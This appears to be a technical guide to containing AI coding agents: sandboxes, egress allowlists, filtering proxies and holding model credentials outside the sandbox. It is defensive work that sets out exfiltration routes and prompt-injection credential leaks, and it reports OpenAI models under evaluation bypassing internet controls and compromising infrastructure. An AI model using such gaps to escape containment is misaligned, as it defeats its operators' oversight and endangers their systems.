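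OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex from ordinary Windows permissions. Every Windows process carries a *token*, which records whose permissions it has. Codex runs commands with a restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on a short list in the token have permission. Codex creates an artificial identity for that list and gives it write access only to the workspace.

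Codex needs separate user accounts to limit network access because Windows Firewall cannot target the artificial identity. It creates two local users and adds a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Codex runs commands that should have no network access as that user. Creating the users and the rule requires administrator approval, so OpenAI calls this design the *elevated* sandbox.

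Some company laptops block those setup steps. Codex then falls back to an *unelevated* sandbox, which still limits writing files but runs commands as the real user. It discourages network access through settings such as a proxy address that leads nowhere. Wiesen calls these settings "advisory" because a program can ignore them and connect directly. A host that needs network limits should not rely on the unelevated sandbox for them.

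Even the elevated version depends on sensible permissions elsewhere on the machine. The list in the token also includes the Windows "Everyone" group, so a write to a folder that everyone may write to can pass both checks. That is probably why Codex warns users when it finds such folders.

In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed a native Windows sandbox for Claude Code as planned. Windows users could run Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, where its sandbox uses bubblewrap. The older WSL1 lacks the kernel features that bubblewrap needs.

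### When the shared kernel is the weak point

With all of these mechanisms, the agent shares a kernel with the rest of the machine. A hostile program may be able to exploit a serious kernel flaw to get past every rule. An ordinary container has the same weakness, because Docker on Linux is largely a convenient way to combine namespaces, seccomp and a prepared set of files.

*gVisor* reduces the host kernel's exposure by adding a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. When a sandboxed process makes a system call, gVisor handles it and makes a much smaller range of calls to the host kernel, so many kernel flaws become hard to reach. The drawbacks are slower system calls and some incompatibility, which Wang and Zheng consider a particular problem for build tools.

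A *virtual machine* (VM) isolates the agent further by giving it its own kernel. A program called a *hypervisor* runs the VM, and the processor keeps the VM's memory separate from the rest of the machine. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside still has to break through the hypervisor or the virtual devices it provides. A VM needs processor support for virtualisation and takes longer to start. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents escaping from VMs as well as containers.

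Anthropic uses each kind of boundary in a different product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains the choices:

| Product | Where the code runs | Boundary | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | Anthropic's servers | A gVisor container for each session | Anthropic has to protect its own systems, and customers from one another |
| Claude Code | The user's machine | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Developers need their own tools and can usually judge a command |
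| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work | The user's machine | A VM | Most users cannot judge a shell command, so the boundary has to be always on |

For the two products that run on a user's machine, Anthropic matches the isolation to how well the user can supervise the agent. This is sensible, but it may expect too much of developers. In Anthropic's own data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, which fits the approval fatigue its engineers describe. By Anthropic's reasoning, a host that runs episodes unattended should use isolation closer to Cowork's VM than to Claude Code's sandbox.

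Cowork's VM contains only the folder that the user selected and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the VM. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for the VM, two of which would still work if the agent took full control of the VM's kernel.

Anthropic first ran both Cowork's agent loop and its code execution in the VM, but this made Cowork unusable when the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop out. It considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still restricts the code that the agent runs. That argument is weaker for an external agent because the host did not write its loop.

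The VM also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies often use to monitor every program on a laptop. Cowork appears to this software as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How OpenShell divides the work

A host does not have to assemble these parts itself. OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, and it can run Claude Code and Codex. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its main parts as of version 0.1.2:

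- The *gateway* is the part that users deal with. Through it they create agents, supply policies and credentials, and exchange messages with a running agent.
- The *sandbox* holds the agent and its tools.
- The *broker* is a small process inside the sandbox that starts the agent as its child. It uses Landlock to limit the agent's files and seccomp to catch its network calls.
- The *supervisor* runs outside the sandbox, one for each agent. It checks outgoing connections against the policy, adds any credentials and opens the real connection.

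A *compute driver* puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

When `pip` tries to download `tabulate`, the broker catches the call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks whether the policy allows PyPI, opens the connection and relays the data. If hostile code takes over the broker, that code can still reach the network only through the supervisor.

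Running the supervisor outside the sandbox is a recent improvement. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* still described a supervisor inside each sandbox, closer to the agent it restricted. NVIDIA's current product page puts the supervisor outside. It also describes a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within the operator's limits.

According to NVIDIA's overview, the limits on files and processes are fixed once the sandbox exists, while network rules can change during an episode. A host therefore has to set file access before the agent starts, but it can revoke access to a network destination later.

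Two containers on one machine still share a kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could reach the supervisor. OpenShell can use VMs instead. NVIDIA says that on a Mac, Landlock and seccomp run inside the Linux VM that comes with Docker Desktop.

Airlock, a research system by Abdollahi and colleagues, puts the agent and the supervisor in two *confidential VMs*, which the processor protects even from the machine's own operating system. Most hosts cannot use this design yet, because it needs Arm hardware that no commercial processor offered when it was tested. On a development board that imitates this hardware, file performance and the delay for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

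### Sandlock, and what it costs

Sandlock is designed to add so little overhead that every command can run in isolation. It runs on Linux and does not require administrator rights, container images or namespaces. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that can be set in advance, such as which directories are writable. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles rules that depend on what a program does while it runs.

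Suppose the policy allows only certain servers and a test tries to connect to one:

1. Seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory and checks the copy against the allowlist.
3. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection for the program, using its own copy of the address.

The copy matters because if the supervisor only approved the original call, the program could change the address between the check and the connection. When Sandlock can't decide safely, it refuses the operation.

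The supervisor can also tighten the limits during a run. A host could allow network access for `pip install tabulate` and withdraw it when `pytest` starts. Sandlock can also hold back file changes so that the host can inspect them before keeping or discarding them.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a six-core Ryzen 5 laptop processor running Linux 6.18. They timed the trivial command `/bin/echo`, the Redis database serving 50 simultaneous clients, and a small message sent back and forth between two programs. They ran each test without a sandbox, in Sandlock, and in Docker's usual mode, which runs with administrator rights.

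| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | Roughly 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Message round trip, with Sandlock's supervisor handling each send | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

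The start-up result is the most useful for coding agents because they run many short commands. The Redis result is less informative. Redis keeps its data in memory, and the test used Sandlock's default static rules, so the supervisor probably had little to do. A policy that names particular servers would use the supervisor much more. The extra 35 µs per message is still negligible compared with an inference call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds by the paper's estimate.

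Wang and Zheng confirmed that `pytest`, `make` and `node` run under Sandlock, but they did not time a build or a test suite. They also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and Sandlock passed them all. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not how well they resist a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng made the measurements themselves, and Wang works for the company behind Sandlock.

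The paper excludes kernel flaws from what Sandlock protects against and recommends a small VM for hostile code from many customers. Any new sandbox also warrants caution. Anthropic found that standard components held up across its products, while the flaws appeared in the software it had built around them, and Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of fairly new code. A host should probably prefer bubblewrap unless it needs rules that change during a run or cannot create namespaces.

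### Mechanisms compared

Most of the start-up times below come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng, who do not explain how they measured gVisor, bubblewrap or the small VM, so the figures are only rough. Start-up time matters most for a command sandbox, which may start dozens of times in an episode. A process sandbox starts once, so a 300 ms delay is hardly noticeable in an episode that lasts several minutes.

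| Mechanism | What it isolates | What it needs | Start-up cost | Where it fails to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Files, processes and network | Linux with user namespaces | About 30 ms | Containers that forbid nested namespaces; Ubuntu 24.04 and later without an AppArmor change; WSL1 |
| Landlock | File paths; TCP ports in newer versions | Linux 5.13 or later | Part of Sandlock's 5 ms | Older kernels, or kernels with Landlock turned off |
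| Seccomp | System calls | Linux 3.17 or later | Part of Sandlock's 5 ms | Older kernels |
| Sandlock | Files, network and system calls | Linux 6.12 or later | About 5 ms | Older kernels, where it refuses to start |
| Seatbelt | Files and network | macOS | No published figure | Other operating systems |
| Codex's elevated Windows sandbox | File writes and network | Administrator approval at setup | No published figure; the first setup can be slow | Company machines that block new accounts or firewall rules |
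| Docker container | Files, processes and network | Administrator rights, or extra setup to run without them | About 300 ms without administrator rights | Inside another container, unless the outer one allows it |
| gVisor | The same as a container, plus most of the real kernel | Linux | About 200 ms | Programs that need system calls it does not support |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | Processor support for virtualisation | About 100 ms for a small VM; longer for a full one | Cloud and CI machines that do not allow a VM inside a VM |

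## How can the agent reach its model without reaching the rest of the internet?

A coding agent needs its model, which usually runs on another company's servers. In the running example, Claude Code needs an internet connection for all five inference calls, `pip` needs one for a single download, and `pytest` should not need one. The host has to let Claude Code reach its model without giving everything else in the sandbox the same access.

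### The inference exception

Limiting the agent to its model is easiest with a command sandbox. Claude Code makes its inference calls from outside the sandbox, so the host can block all network access for sandboxed commands. The host still has to set permission rules for the WebFetch tool, because Anthropic notes that `allowedDomains`, the allowlist for sandboxed commands, does not restrict WebFetch.

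Claude may also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox after the sandbox has blocked it. Anthropic requires the user's permission for this, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false rules it out. A host that approves prompts automatically should use that setting, because otherwise the first blocked download could be rerun with no network limits.

A process sandbox contains the agent itself, so the allowlist has to include the company that runs the model. This entry, the *inference exception*, is easy to forget. Docker shows a sample policy that lets a sandbox reach only package registries, and warns that this policy would also cut the agent off from its model.

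If the rules list only destinations, the exception applies to every process in the sandbox, so code in a hostile test file can connect to `api.anthropic.com` as easily as Claude Code can. That code could send stolen data in a request made with an attacker's API key, and the request would go to the attacker's account. This kind of theft is unlikely, and the risk is far smaller than with an open connection.

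Rules can also name the program that makes the connection. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same block of the policy. A block that pairs `claude` with `api.anthropic.com` therefore doesn't let `pytest` connect to that address.

This works less well for package downloads. `pip` and `pytest` are both Python programs, so to the operating system they are the same Python interpreter running different files. A rule that lets Python reach PyPI for `pip` would let a hostile test reach it too. NVIDIA's rules for NemoClaw, a ready-made OpenShell setup for an agent called OpenClaw, have the same weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the rule for the JavaScript package registry applies to `node`, which can run any JavaScript file.

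OpenShell can also keep the provider off the allowlist. The agent sends its inference calls to a local address, `https://inference.local`, and a gateway outside the sandbox forwards them to the provider. Such a gateway can hold the model key, so the agent never has it.

### How the proxy decides

A *filtering proxy* runs outside the sandbox and makes connections on behalf of the programs inside. Products differ in the details, but when `pip` asks for `tabulate`, a careful proxy works like this:

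1. Before the agent starts, the host removes or blocks every network route except the one to the proxy.
2. `pip` asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
3. The proxy puts the hostname into a standard form and compares it with the allowlist.
4. If the name matches, the proxy looks up its numerical address.
5. The proxy refuses the connection if the address belongs to a private network or to the machine itself.
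6. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked and passes data in both directions.

If a check fails, the proxy returns an error and should log the attempt.

The rest of the procedure depends on step 1 because programs can ignore proxy settings, so direct connections have to fail. Under OpenShell, NVIDIA turns off networking in a Docker container and connects the container to the outside through a private Unix socket. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under restrictions like those in large companies. It instead used a firewall that rejected any traffic from the agent's user account that bypassed the proxy. The proxy belonged to the administrator account, so the agent could not stop or reconfigure it. This kind of firewall protects the host only while the agent cannot become an administrator.

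The standard form in step 3 matters because several spellings can refer to one host. Hostnames are case-insensitive and may end in a dot, so `PyPI.org.` is the same host as `pypi.org`. A proxy that didn't account for this could let a blocked name through under another spelling.

An allowlist entry also means different things in different products. The table compares the rules of Davidovich and colleagues with those in GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers agents running in GitHub's automated workflows.

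| Entry | Davidovich and colleagues | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only | That host and all its subdomains |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains only | Subdomains and `example.com` itself |

A host that copies an allowlist from one system to another can therefore allow more than it meant to. Under GitHub's rules, `pypi.org` also covers `test.pypi.org`, a separate index where developers try out uploads. In both GitHub and Claude Code, a blocked entry overrides a broader allowed one, so the host can block the extra domains.

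The proxy does the lookup in step 4 so that programs in the sandbox don't have to. A lookup sends the name being looked up to an outside server. If programs could make their own lookups, they could send out small amounts of data in those names, and the allowlist would not apply to those lookups.

Step 5 is necessary because the owner of a hostname can point it at any address, including one inside the host's own network. This is a particular concern on cloud machines, many of which have a *metadata address* from which programs on the machine can request credentials. Davidovich and colleagues block metadata and private addresses, and check each address after the lookup so that an allowed name cannot lead to a blocked one. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* describes the same check in OpenShell. An operator can permit chosen private addresses, but the proxy still refuses loopback addresses,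 which lead back to the machine itself, and link-local addresses, which include the usual metadata address.

In step 6, the proxy has to use the address it checked, because a second lookup of the name might return a different one. Sandlock's supervisor connects using its own copy of an address for a similar reason.

The response to a blocked request depends on whether anybody is watching. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, the agent received only an HTTP 403 error ("forbidden"), with no further explanation. Claude Code normally asks the user about a new domain, unless a managed setting called `allowManagedDomainsOnly` makes it refuse automatically. NVIDIA's NemoClaw shows an operator the host, the port and the calling program. If the operator approves, NemoClaw adds the destination to the policy for the rest of the session, so one approval can allow many later requests. An unattended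 host should refuse the request, because nobody is there to review it.

To install `tabulate`, the example also needs both `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` on the allowlist. `pip` finds packages through the first but downloads the files from the second, so the download would fail if only `pypi.org` were allowed.

### What a hostname leaves out

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind `https`. A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic can identify the host a program is connecting to, but cannot read the requests. It therefore has to apply the same rule to very different requests for the same host.

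| What differs | A request the host wants | A request it does not want |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Download the project's repository from `github.com` | Download a stranger's repository from `github.com` |
| Method | Download a package from a registry | Upload source code to the same registry |
| Account | An inference call with the host's API key | An inference call with somebody else's key |

The program that makes the request supplies the hostname. Anthropic warns that a program in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed host and still reach a different one. The sandbox's built-in proxy cannot catch this because it does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic also warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data out, and suggests a custom proxy for hosts that need a stronger guarantee.

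A decrypting proxy makes two encrypted connections, one to the program and one to the real server. It presents the program with a certificate it has made for that server. The program accepts the certificate because the host has configured the sandbox to trust the *certificate authority* (CA) that signed it. The proxy can then read each request before passing it on.

The main benefit of decrypting traffic is finer rules. OpenShell can limit a destination to certain methods and paths, for example to allow only downloads. GitHub's firewall can allow a single organisation's pages on `github.com` and block the rest of the site, but the decryption this requires is off by default.

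Even these rules do not restrict whose account a request uses. An inference call with a stranger's key has the same method and path as any other, so the proxy would also have to check the key or replace it with the host's own. A downloads-only rule still lets a program send a little data in the address it requests. Only the server on the allowlist receives that data, so it is much less useful to an attacker than an upload that others can read.

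Decryption takes work to set up. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model in sandboxes where the team added its CA to the operating system's list of trusted authorities and to the separate lists used by language runtimes, then configured common package managers to use it. Programs with their own lists needed further work. Some programs accept only one particular certificate (*certificate pinning*), and the strictest of these do not work with decryption at all.

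Claude Code should be manageable. Anthropic says Claude Code trusts the operating system's certificates as well as its own bundled set. Copies installed through npm on older versions of Node.js do not read the system's certificates, but they accept an extra certificate through an environment variable. Claude Code does not support SOCKS, a common type of proxy, so the host has to provide an HTTP proxy.

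When a connection cannot be decrypted, NVIDIA lets an operator turn off decryption for that destination, and the proxy then forwards the traffic without inspecting its contents. A decrypting proxy handles source code and keys in readable form, so it needs strong protection.

Shortening the allowlist is usually a better first step than adding decryption. If the list contains only the model provider and a server that the host runs, the main thing left to check is which account the requests use. Decryption is probably worth the trouble if the list includes `github.com` or a cloud storage service, because anyone can open an account there.

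### Three policies for the same task

The three policies below for the running example use a simplified notation. The proxy refuses everything that a policy does not list. All three policies assume that Claude Code uses an API key instead of an account.

```
# 1. Provider only
allow api.anthropic.com:443

# 2. Provider and package mirror
allow api.anthropic.com:443      program: claude   POST to inference paths
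allow packages.example.com:443   any program       GET only

# 3. Broad developer list
allow api.anthropic.com:443
allow pypi.org:443, files.pythonhosted.org:443
allow github.com:443, *.amazonaws.com:443, *.googleapis.com:443
allow ... about 200 more names
```

`GET` fetches data, and `POST` is a common method for sending it. The second policy needs a proxy that identifies programs and decrypts traffic. Its *package mirror* is a server where the host keeps copies of packages.

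| What happens | Provider only | Provider and mirror | Broad list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code calls its model | Works | Works | Works |
| `pip install tabulate` | Fails | Works, from the mirror | Works, from PyPI |
| A hostile test contacts an unknown server | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A hostile test contacts the model provider | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| A hostile test uploads to a stranger's cloud storage | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

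The provider-only policy is suitable when the sandbox already contains everything the task needs. Here `tabulate` is missing, so the download would fail and Claude might look for a workaround. It would be better to install the project's dependencies before starting the agent. The host could also put the package files in a read-only folder and point `pip` at it, so that installing them needs no network access.

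How often tasks need servers other than the model provider's will vary. Davidovich and colleagues found that the reference solutions for 36 of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, needed at least one outside server. These tasks are more varied than ordinary work on one repository, where the host can often find out in advance what the project depends on.

With the second policy, the proxy may block an internal mirror, which usually has a private address that step 5 refuses, so the host has to allow that one address and leave the rest blocked. The host also has to configure `pip` to use the mirror, or have the proxy redirect PyPI requests there.

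The broad list is the easiest to use, because almost any project will install and build without special settings. It blocks the simplest kind of theft, in which a program sends data to an attacker's own server. But the list includes cloud services that rent storage to anyone, so an attacker can open an account with one of them and have the data sent there.

### Allowlists in use

The lists that companies and researchers publish range from three hosts to more than 200.

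| List | Destinations | What the rules check | Includes storage open to any customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw's entry for Claude Code | 3 | Host, port, program, method and some paths | No |
| GitLab's fixed list | 4 | Hostname | Only through `gitlab.com`, for customers of the public service |
| GitLab's recommended list, off by default | About 170 | Hostname | Yes |
| Davidovich and colleagues | 205, plus the agent vendor's own server | Hostname, then address | Yes |

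NemoClaw's entry is the most precise. In version 0.0.12, it applied only to the program `/usr/local/bin/claude` and allowed three hosts:

- `api.anthropic.com`, for POST requests to inference paths
- `statsig.anthropic.com`, for POST requests
- `sentry.io`, for GET requests only

Sentry collects error reports for many companies, and programs send those reports by POST. The GET-only rule therefore presumably blocks Claude Code's reports and any other data a program might hide in them. Package requests need separate entries, and the default policy does not include GitHub.

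NVIDIA's description of the inference exception is less clear. Its documentation lists a rule that lets Claude Code contact Anthropic directly, but also says that the default policy allows only the local inference route. These are hard to reconcile. A May 2026 copy of the table begins with NVIDIA's own inference servers instead of the Claude Code entry, so the entry may have changed. A host should read the policy file in the version it installs.

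GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* covers the agents that GitLab runs on build servers inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Its fixed allowlist consists of `localhost`, `host.docker.internal`, the customer's GitLab site, and the service that coordinates GitLab's agents. The list includes no model provider, probably because the coordinating service handles the inference calls. An external agent such as Claude Code would need its provider added to the list.

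The first two names refer to the agent's own machine and the machine that runs its container. GitLab always allows both, but NVIDIA always refuses loopback addresses. Anyone who copies GitLab's list should check which services are listening on those machines.

GitLab's recommended list adds code-hosting sites, package registries for most programming languages, and cloud services. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an attacker could use these destinations to take data out. That is the right default because the list includes `storage.googleapis.com` and every storage address under `s3.amazonaws.com`.

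Davidovich and colleagues adapted their 205 names from Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web. Their list is broader than GitLab's in places, covering everything under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com` and several services that collect monitoring data. They measured how such restrictions affect an agent's work, not how well they protect data, so the study does not show that the list is safe. A long list is less dangerous on a temporary cloud machine that holds one repository than on a developer's laptop, where a program may be able to read much more.

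The study does show that a list of allowed hosts controls only loosely what comes in, because blocking one site does not keep out a package or file that an allowed site also carries. The reference solutions needed 30 domains, of which the list contained nine. The researchers chose not to add the other 21, but this alone made only one task impossible, because allowed servers had equivalents of everything else. For example, the list excluded CRAN, the main source of R language packages, but allowed conda-forge, which had the same packages. It also excluded Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but the researchers solved one task by downloading identical model files from a storage address under `amazonaws.com`.

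GitHub lets users build an allowlist from named groups of domains. For the running example, a user could write `defaults`, which covers basic infrastructure, and `python`, which covers Python's package servers. GitHub recommends groups over individual domains, but individual domains are safer for a host with a narrow, repeated task because a group may include servers that the task never uses.

GitHub also applies the allowlist to the text an agent writes, removing links to unlisted domains. An injected instruction might lead an agent to put private data into a link in a comment. If somebody clicked the link, their browser would send the data out of the company, and the proxy couldn't block the request because it would come from outside any sandbox.

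### Package mirrors

A mirror can replace dozens of registry names with one server. Some mirrors hold a fixed set of packages. Others fetch a missing package from the public registry when a program requests it, and keep a copy. Fetching on demand is more convenient, but the mirror then needs its own internet connection.

The Reflection Team built mirrors into its network controls. Agents needed to install packages during training, but the team worried that open access would let them harm outside systems, overload them with requests, or find ways to cheat on their tasks. A request from an agent goes through two stages:

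1. A component attached to each sandbox examines the traffic. It considers the destination, the protocol, the hostname lookup and, where necessary, the server's TLS identity. It then allows the request, refuses it, or redirects it to an internal mirror or a *snapshot*, which is a copy of a registry from a particular date.
2. Allowed requests go to a shared service, which keeps copies of responses for reuse and logs each request under the sandbox that made it.

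A snapshot also gives some protection against malicious packages. If an attacker takes over `tabulate` and publishes a harmful version today, last month's snapshot will not contain it. The snapshot will also lack today's security fixes, so somebody has to update it and check what has changed.

The shared service makes unusual requests easy to trace because the log shows which sandbox made them. The team says some traffic still reaches outside servers despite the mirrors. The report describes the design but does not measure how well it keeps agents contained.

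### When an allowed service becomes the way out

An allowlist names the servers that an agent can contact directly. If hostile code takes control of one of those servers, it can also reach whatever that server can reach. A compromised mirror that fetches packages from the whole internet could therefore give the sandbox a route there, even though the proxy allows only one internal address.

Even without an attack, an ordinary inference call can bring in text from sites that the allowlist excludes if the model provider offers a web search that runs on its own servers. To keep that text out, the host has to turn the search tool off.

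In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when an agent can reach shared services that have their own connections.

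GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws four practical lessons for anyone who runs a package server that agents can reach:

- Limit the server's outgoing connections to the registries it actually serves. An attacker who takes it over then gains little.
- Block the paths that a package download never uses, especially those for administration, configuration and renewing access tokens.
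- Watch for unusual traffic. Package downloads are normally short and repetitive, so long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any administrative request should raise an alert.
- Protect the server as if it faced the public internet, because any code in the sandbox can try to attack it.

The first lesson is probably the most valuable, because it limits the damage even from undiscovered flaws. In the running example, the host can go further and serve a fixed set of packages as ordinary files. A simple file server needs no outgoing connections and gives an attacker few functions to misuse.

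OpenAI's changes follow the same principle on a larger scale. It now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, apart from a cached service for specific needs. It also enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits. This is OpenAI's own account, and some of the work was still in progress when it published the report in August 2026.

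A smaller host can add a second layer by putting an ordinary firewall around the machine that runs the sandbox. GitLab recommends this for its own agents because they run without network limits when the sandbox cannot start, unless an administrator requires the sandbox. The firewall limits what the agent can reach even if the sandbox or its proxy fails.

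## Who should hold the model credentials, and what can the host see?

An inference call needs a credential as well as a network route, because the model provider has to know whose account to charge. The credential is usually an *API key*, a secret string used to bill each call to an account, or a *subscription login*, a token the agent receives when a user signs in to a paid plan, usually through OAuth. Anyone who copies a key or token can usually use it from another machine until it expires or is revoked.

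The agent can hold the credential, or a proxy outside the sandbox can add it to each request. The host can also run a gateway that stands in for the provider and accepts the host's own tokens. The choice affects what hostile code can steal and how much of the agent's conversation with its model the host can see.

### The agent holds its own login

Most developers use Claude Code or Codex with a login that the agent keeps in their home directory, and a host on the same machine can reuse it. *externagent* does this with Codex. Before an episode, it checks that Codex is logged in and prompts the user to log in if not. It gives the sandboxed process read access to Codex's credential folder and withdraws that access when the episode ends. It never copies the credential into the project or the record of the run.

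The time limit protects less than it seems to. On Linux and macOS, the package's sandbox already lets Codex read the machine's files, so the grant has an effect only on Windows. On any system, hostile code that takes control of Codex can read the login during the episode.

*externagent* limits egress to the model provider, which makes a stolen login harder to send out, but the agent could still leak it through its finished work. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, warns that a prompt-injected agent could search configuration files and logs for credentials, then encode them in an issue, pull request or comment. A network allowlist would not catch a key hidden in a change that the host itself publishes.

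A credential can also leak without an attacker. If the agent opens a file that contains a key, the key becomes part of the next prompt. *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs*, a developer's account of a home-made sandbox for Claude Code, gives this as the reason to keep API credentials away from Claude.

On a CI server, the agent's own credential is usually passed as an environment variable. GitLab still requires this for its Amazon Q and Gemini agents, for which customers must supply their own credentials. An agent receives only the variables named in its configuration. GitLab can mask their values in job logs unless they contain spaces, as a Google service account key does.

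The host sees very little under this arrangement, because the prompts travel encrypted from the agent to the provider. The host can kill the agent, but a stolen copy of the credential keeps working until somebody revokes it. Subscription logins work unchanged, which is the advantage for users who already pay for a subscription.

### A proxy adds the key

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents in isolation, keeps the key on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the process, which for Claude Code goes like this:

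1. The user stores an Anthropic key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. Claude Code starts in the sandbox with a placeholder where it expects its key.
3. Claude Code sends an inference call to `api.anthropic.com`.
4. A proxy on the host intercepts the call, finds the stored key for that domain and writes it into the request in place of whatever credential was there.
5. The proxy forwards the request to Anthropic.

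A hostile test that searches the sandbox finds only the placeholder. Overwriting the credential also prevents a problem from the last section, where hostile code could send data to the provider under an attacker's key. The proxy replaces that key with the host's, so the data goes to the host's own account. Docker's experimental *custom secrets* are weaker here because the proxy looks for one particular placeholder, so it presumably leaves a request with a different key unchanged.

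Subscription logins can work this way too. For Claude Code, Codex and two other agents, Docker handles the sign-in on the host and keeps the token there. If the user has also stored an API key, the key takes precedence, so a forgotten key could lead to unexpected charges. Hosts should look out for a setting called `passthrough`, which sends the real token into the sandbox. For Docker's cloud sandboxes, Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* tells users to give Claude Code an API key, while Codex can use a key or a login.

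Removing a stored key takes effect in running local sandboxes without a restart. A key normally serves all of a user's sandboxes, but the user can also store one for a single sandbox. If only that key is removed, the sandbox goes back to using any shared key, so a host that wants to cut off an agent has to remove both.

The proxy can also fetch the key from a password manager by running a command on the host. Docker advises keeping that command, and any code or settings it loads, outside the folders a sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could alter a program that later runs on the host with access to the key.

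### GitHub Agentic Workflows, container by container

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one virtual machine, where any process can read the keys in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub therefore divides the machine into containers. GitHub's *Security Architecture* classes three of them as trusted and assumes that an attacker may take over the agent's container.

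| Container | What GitHub trusts it with | What it logs |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Setting up network connections, launching the agent's container and enforcing the allowlist | Every request it allows or blocks |
| API proxy | The model key | Authenticated requests, and metadata about model requests and replies |
| MCP gateway | The credentials of MCP servers, and starting those servers | Tool calls made through MCP |
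| Agent | No secrets | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |

Suppose a workflow gives Claude Code the failing test from the running example. One inference call then takes this path:

1. Before the run, a maintainer saves an Anthropic API key among the repository's secrets. GitHub loads it into the API proxy and keeps it out of the agent's container.
2. Claude Code starts with the API proxy as the address of its model and a placeholder as its key.
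3. Claude Code sends its prompt to the API proxy over a private network inside the machine.
4. The API proxy adds the real key and logs the request's metadata.
5. The request passes through the firewall, which checks `api.anthropic.com` against the allowlist and logs the result.
6. Anthropic's reply comes back the same way. It proposes running `pytest`, and Claude Code does so inside its own container.

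Docker's proxy has to decrypt traffic addressed to Anthropic. GitHub avoids this for inference calls because Claude Code addresses them directly to the API proxy.

MCP calls take a different path. To read a GitHub issue, Claude sends a request through the firewall to the MCP gateway, which passes it to an MCP server in a separate container. That server, not the agent, holds a GitHub token. The gateway starts these servers through Docker's socket, which effectively gives it control of the virtual machine. GitHub lists flaws in the gateway among the few things that could break the separation between containers.

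The agent also has no credential that can change the repository, so it can only queue changes such as a comment or a pull request. After it exits, filters enforce limits, such as a maximum of three pull requests, and remove secrets from the text. A second AI agent then looks for leaked credentials and malicious code. If it finds neither, a separate job with narrow write permissions publishes the changes. A filter could probably miss a key that the agent had disguised, so never giving the agent the key helps a great deal.

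GitHub's two descriptions differ on which files the agent can reach. *Under the hood* describes a read-only view of the whole machine, with empty directories covering selected paths. *Security Architecture* describes a mode in which the agent can also read and write the home directory and `/tmp`. A host that copies this design should make sure no credentials remain in either place.

The API proxy prevents theft of the key but not misuse. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate callers inside the agent's container. A hostile test could therefore send its own inference requests through the proxy, at the host's expense, until the episode ends. GitHub lets users limit the number of turns Claude Code takes, but that limit would not count these requests because it covers only the agent's own loop. A spending limit has to be set in the proxy or the provider's account to cover all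 calls.

GitHub does not accept Claude subscription logins, even if the user supplies the token. Besides an API key, GitHub's FAQ lists Workload Identity Federation. With this method, a job proves its identity to Anthropic and receives temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent key.

### The host runs a gateway

The agent connects to a gateway as if it were the model provider. The host can then issue its own tokens and may also choose which model responds.

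For Claude Code and Codex, GitLab's AI Gateway holds the provider keys, and each job receives a gateway token in an environment variable. GitLab's *External agent configuration examples* shows how the job gives Claude Code that token in place of an Anthropic credential and directs its model requests to the gateway. An earlier GitLab guide, *Third-party agents*, explains that customers therefore no longer have to manage and rotate provider keys.

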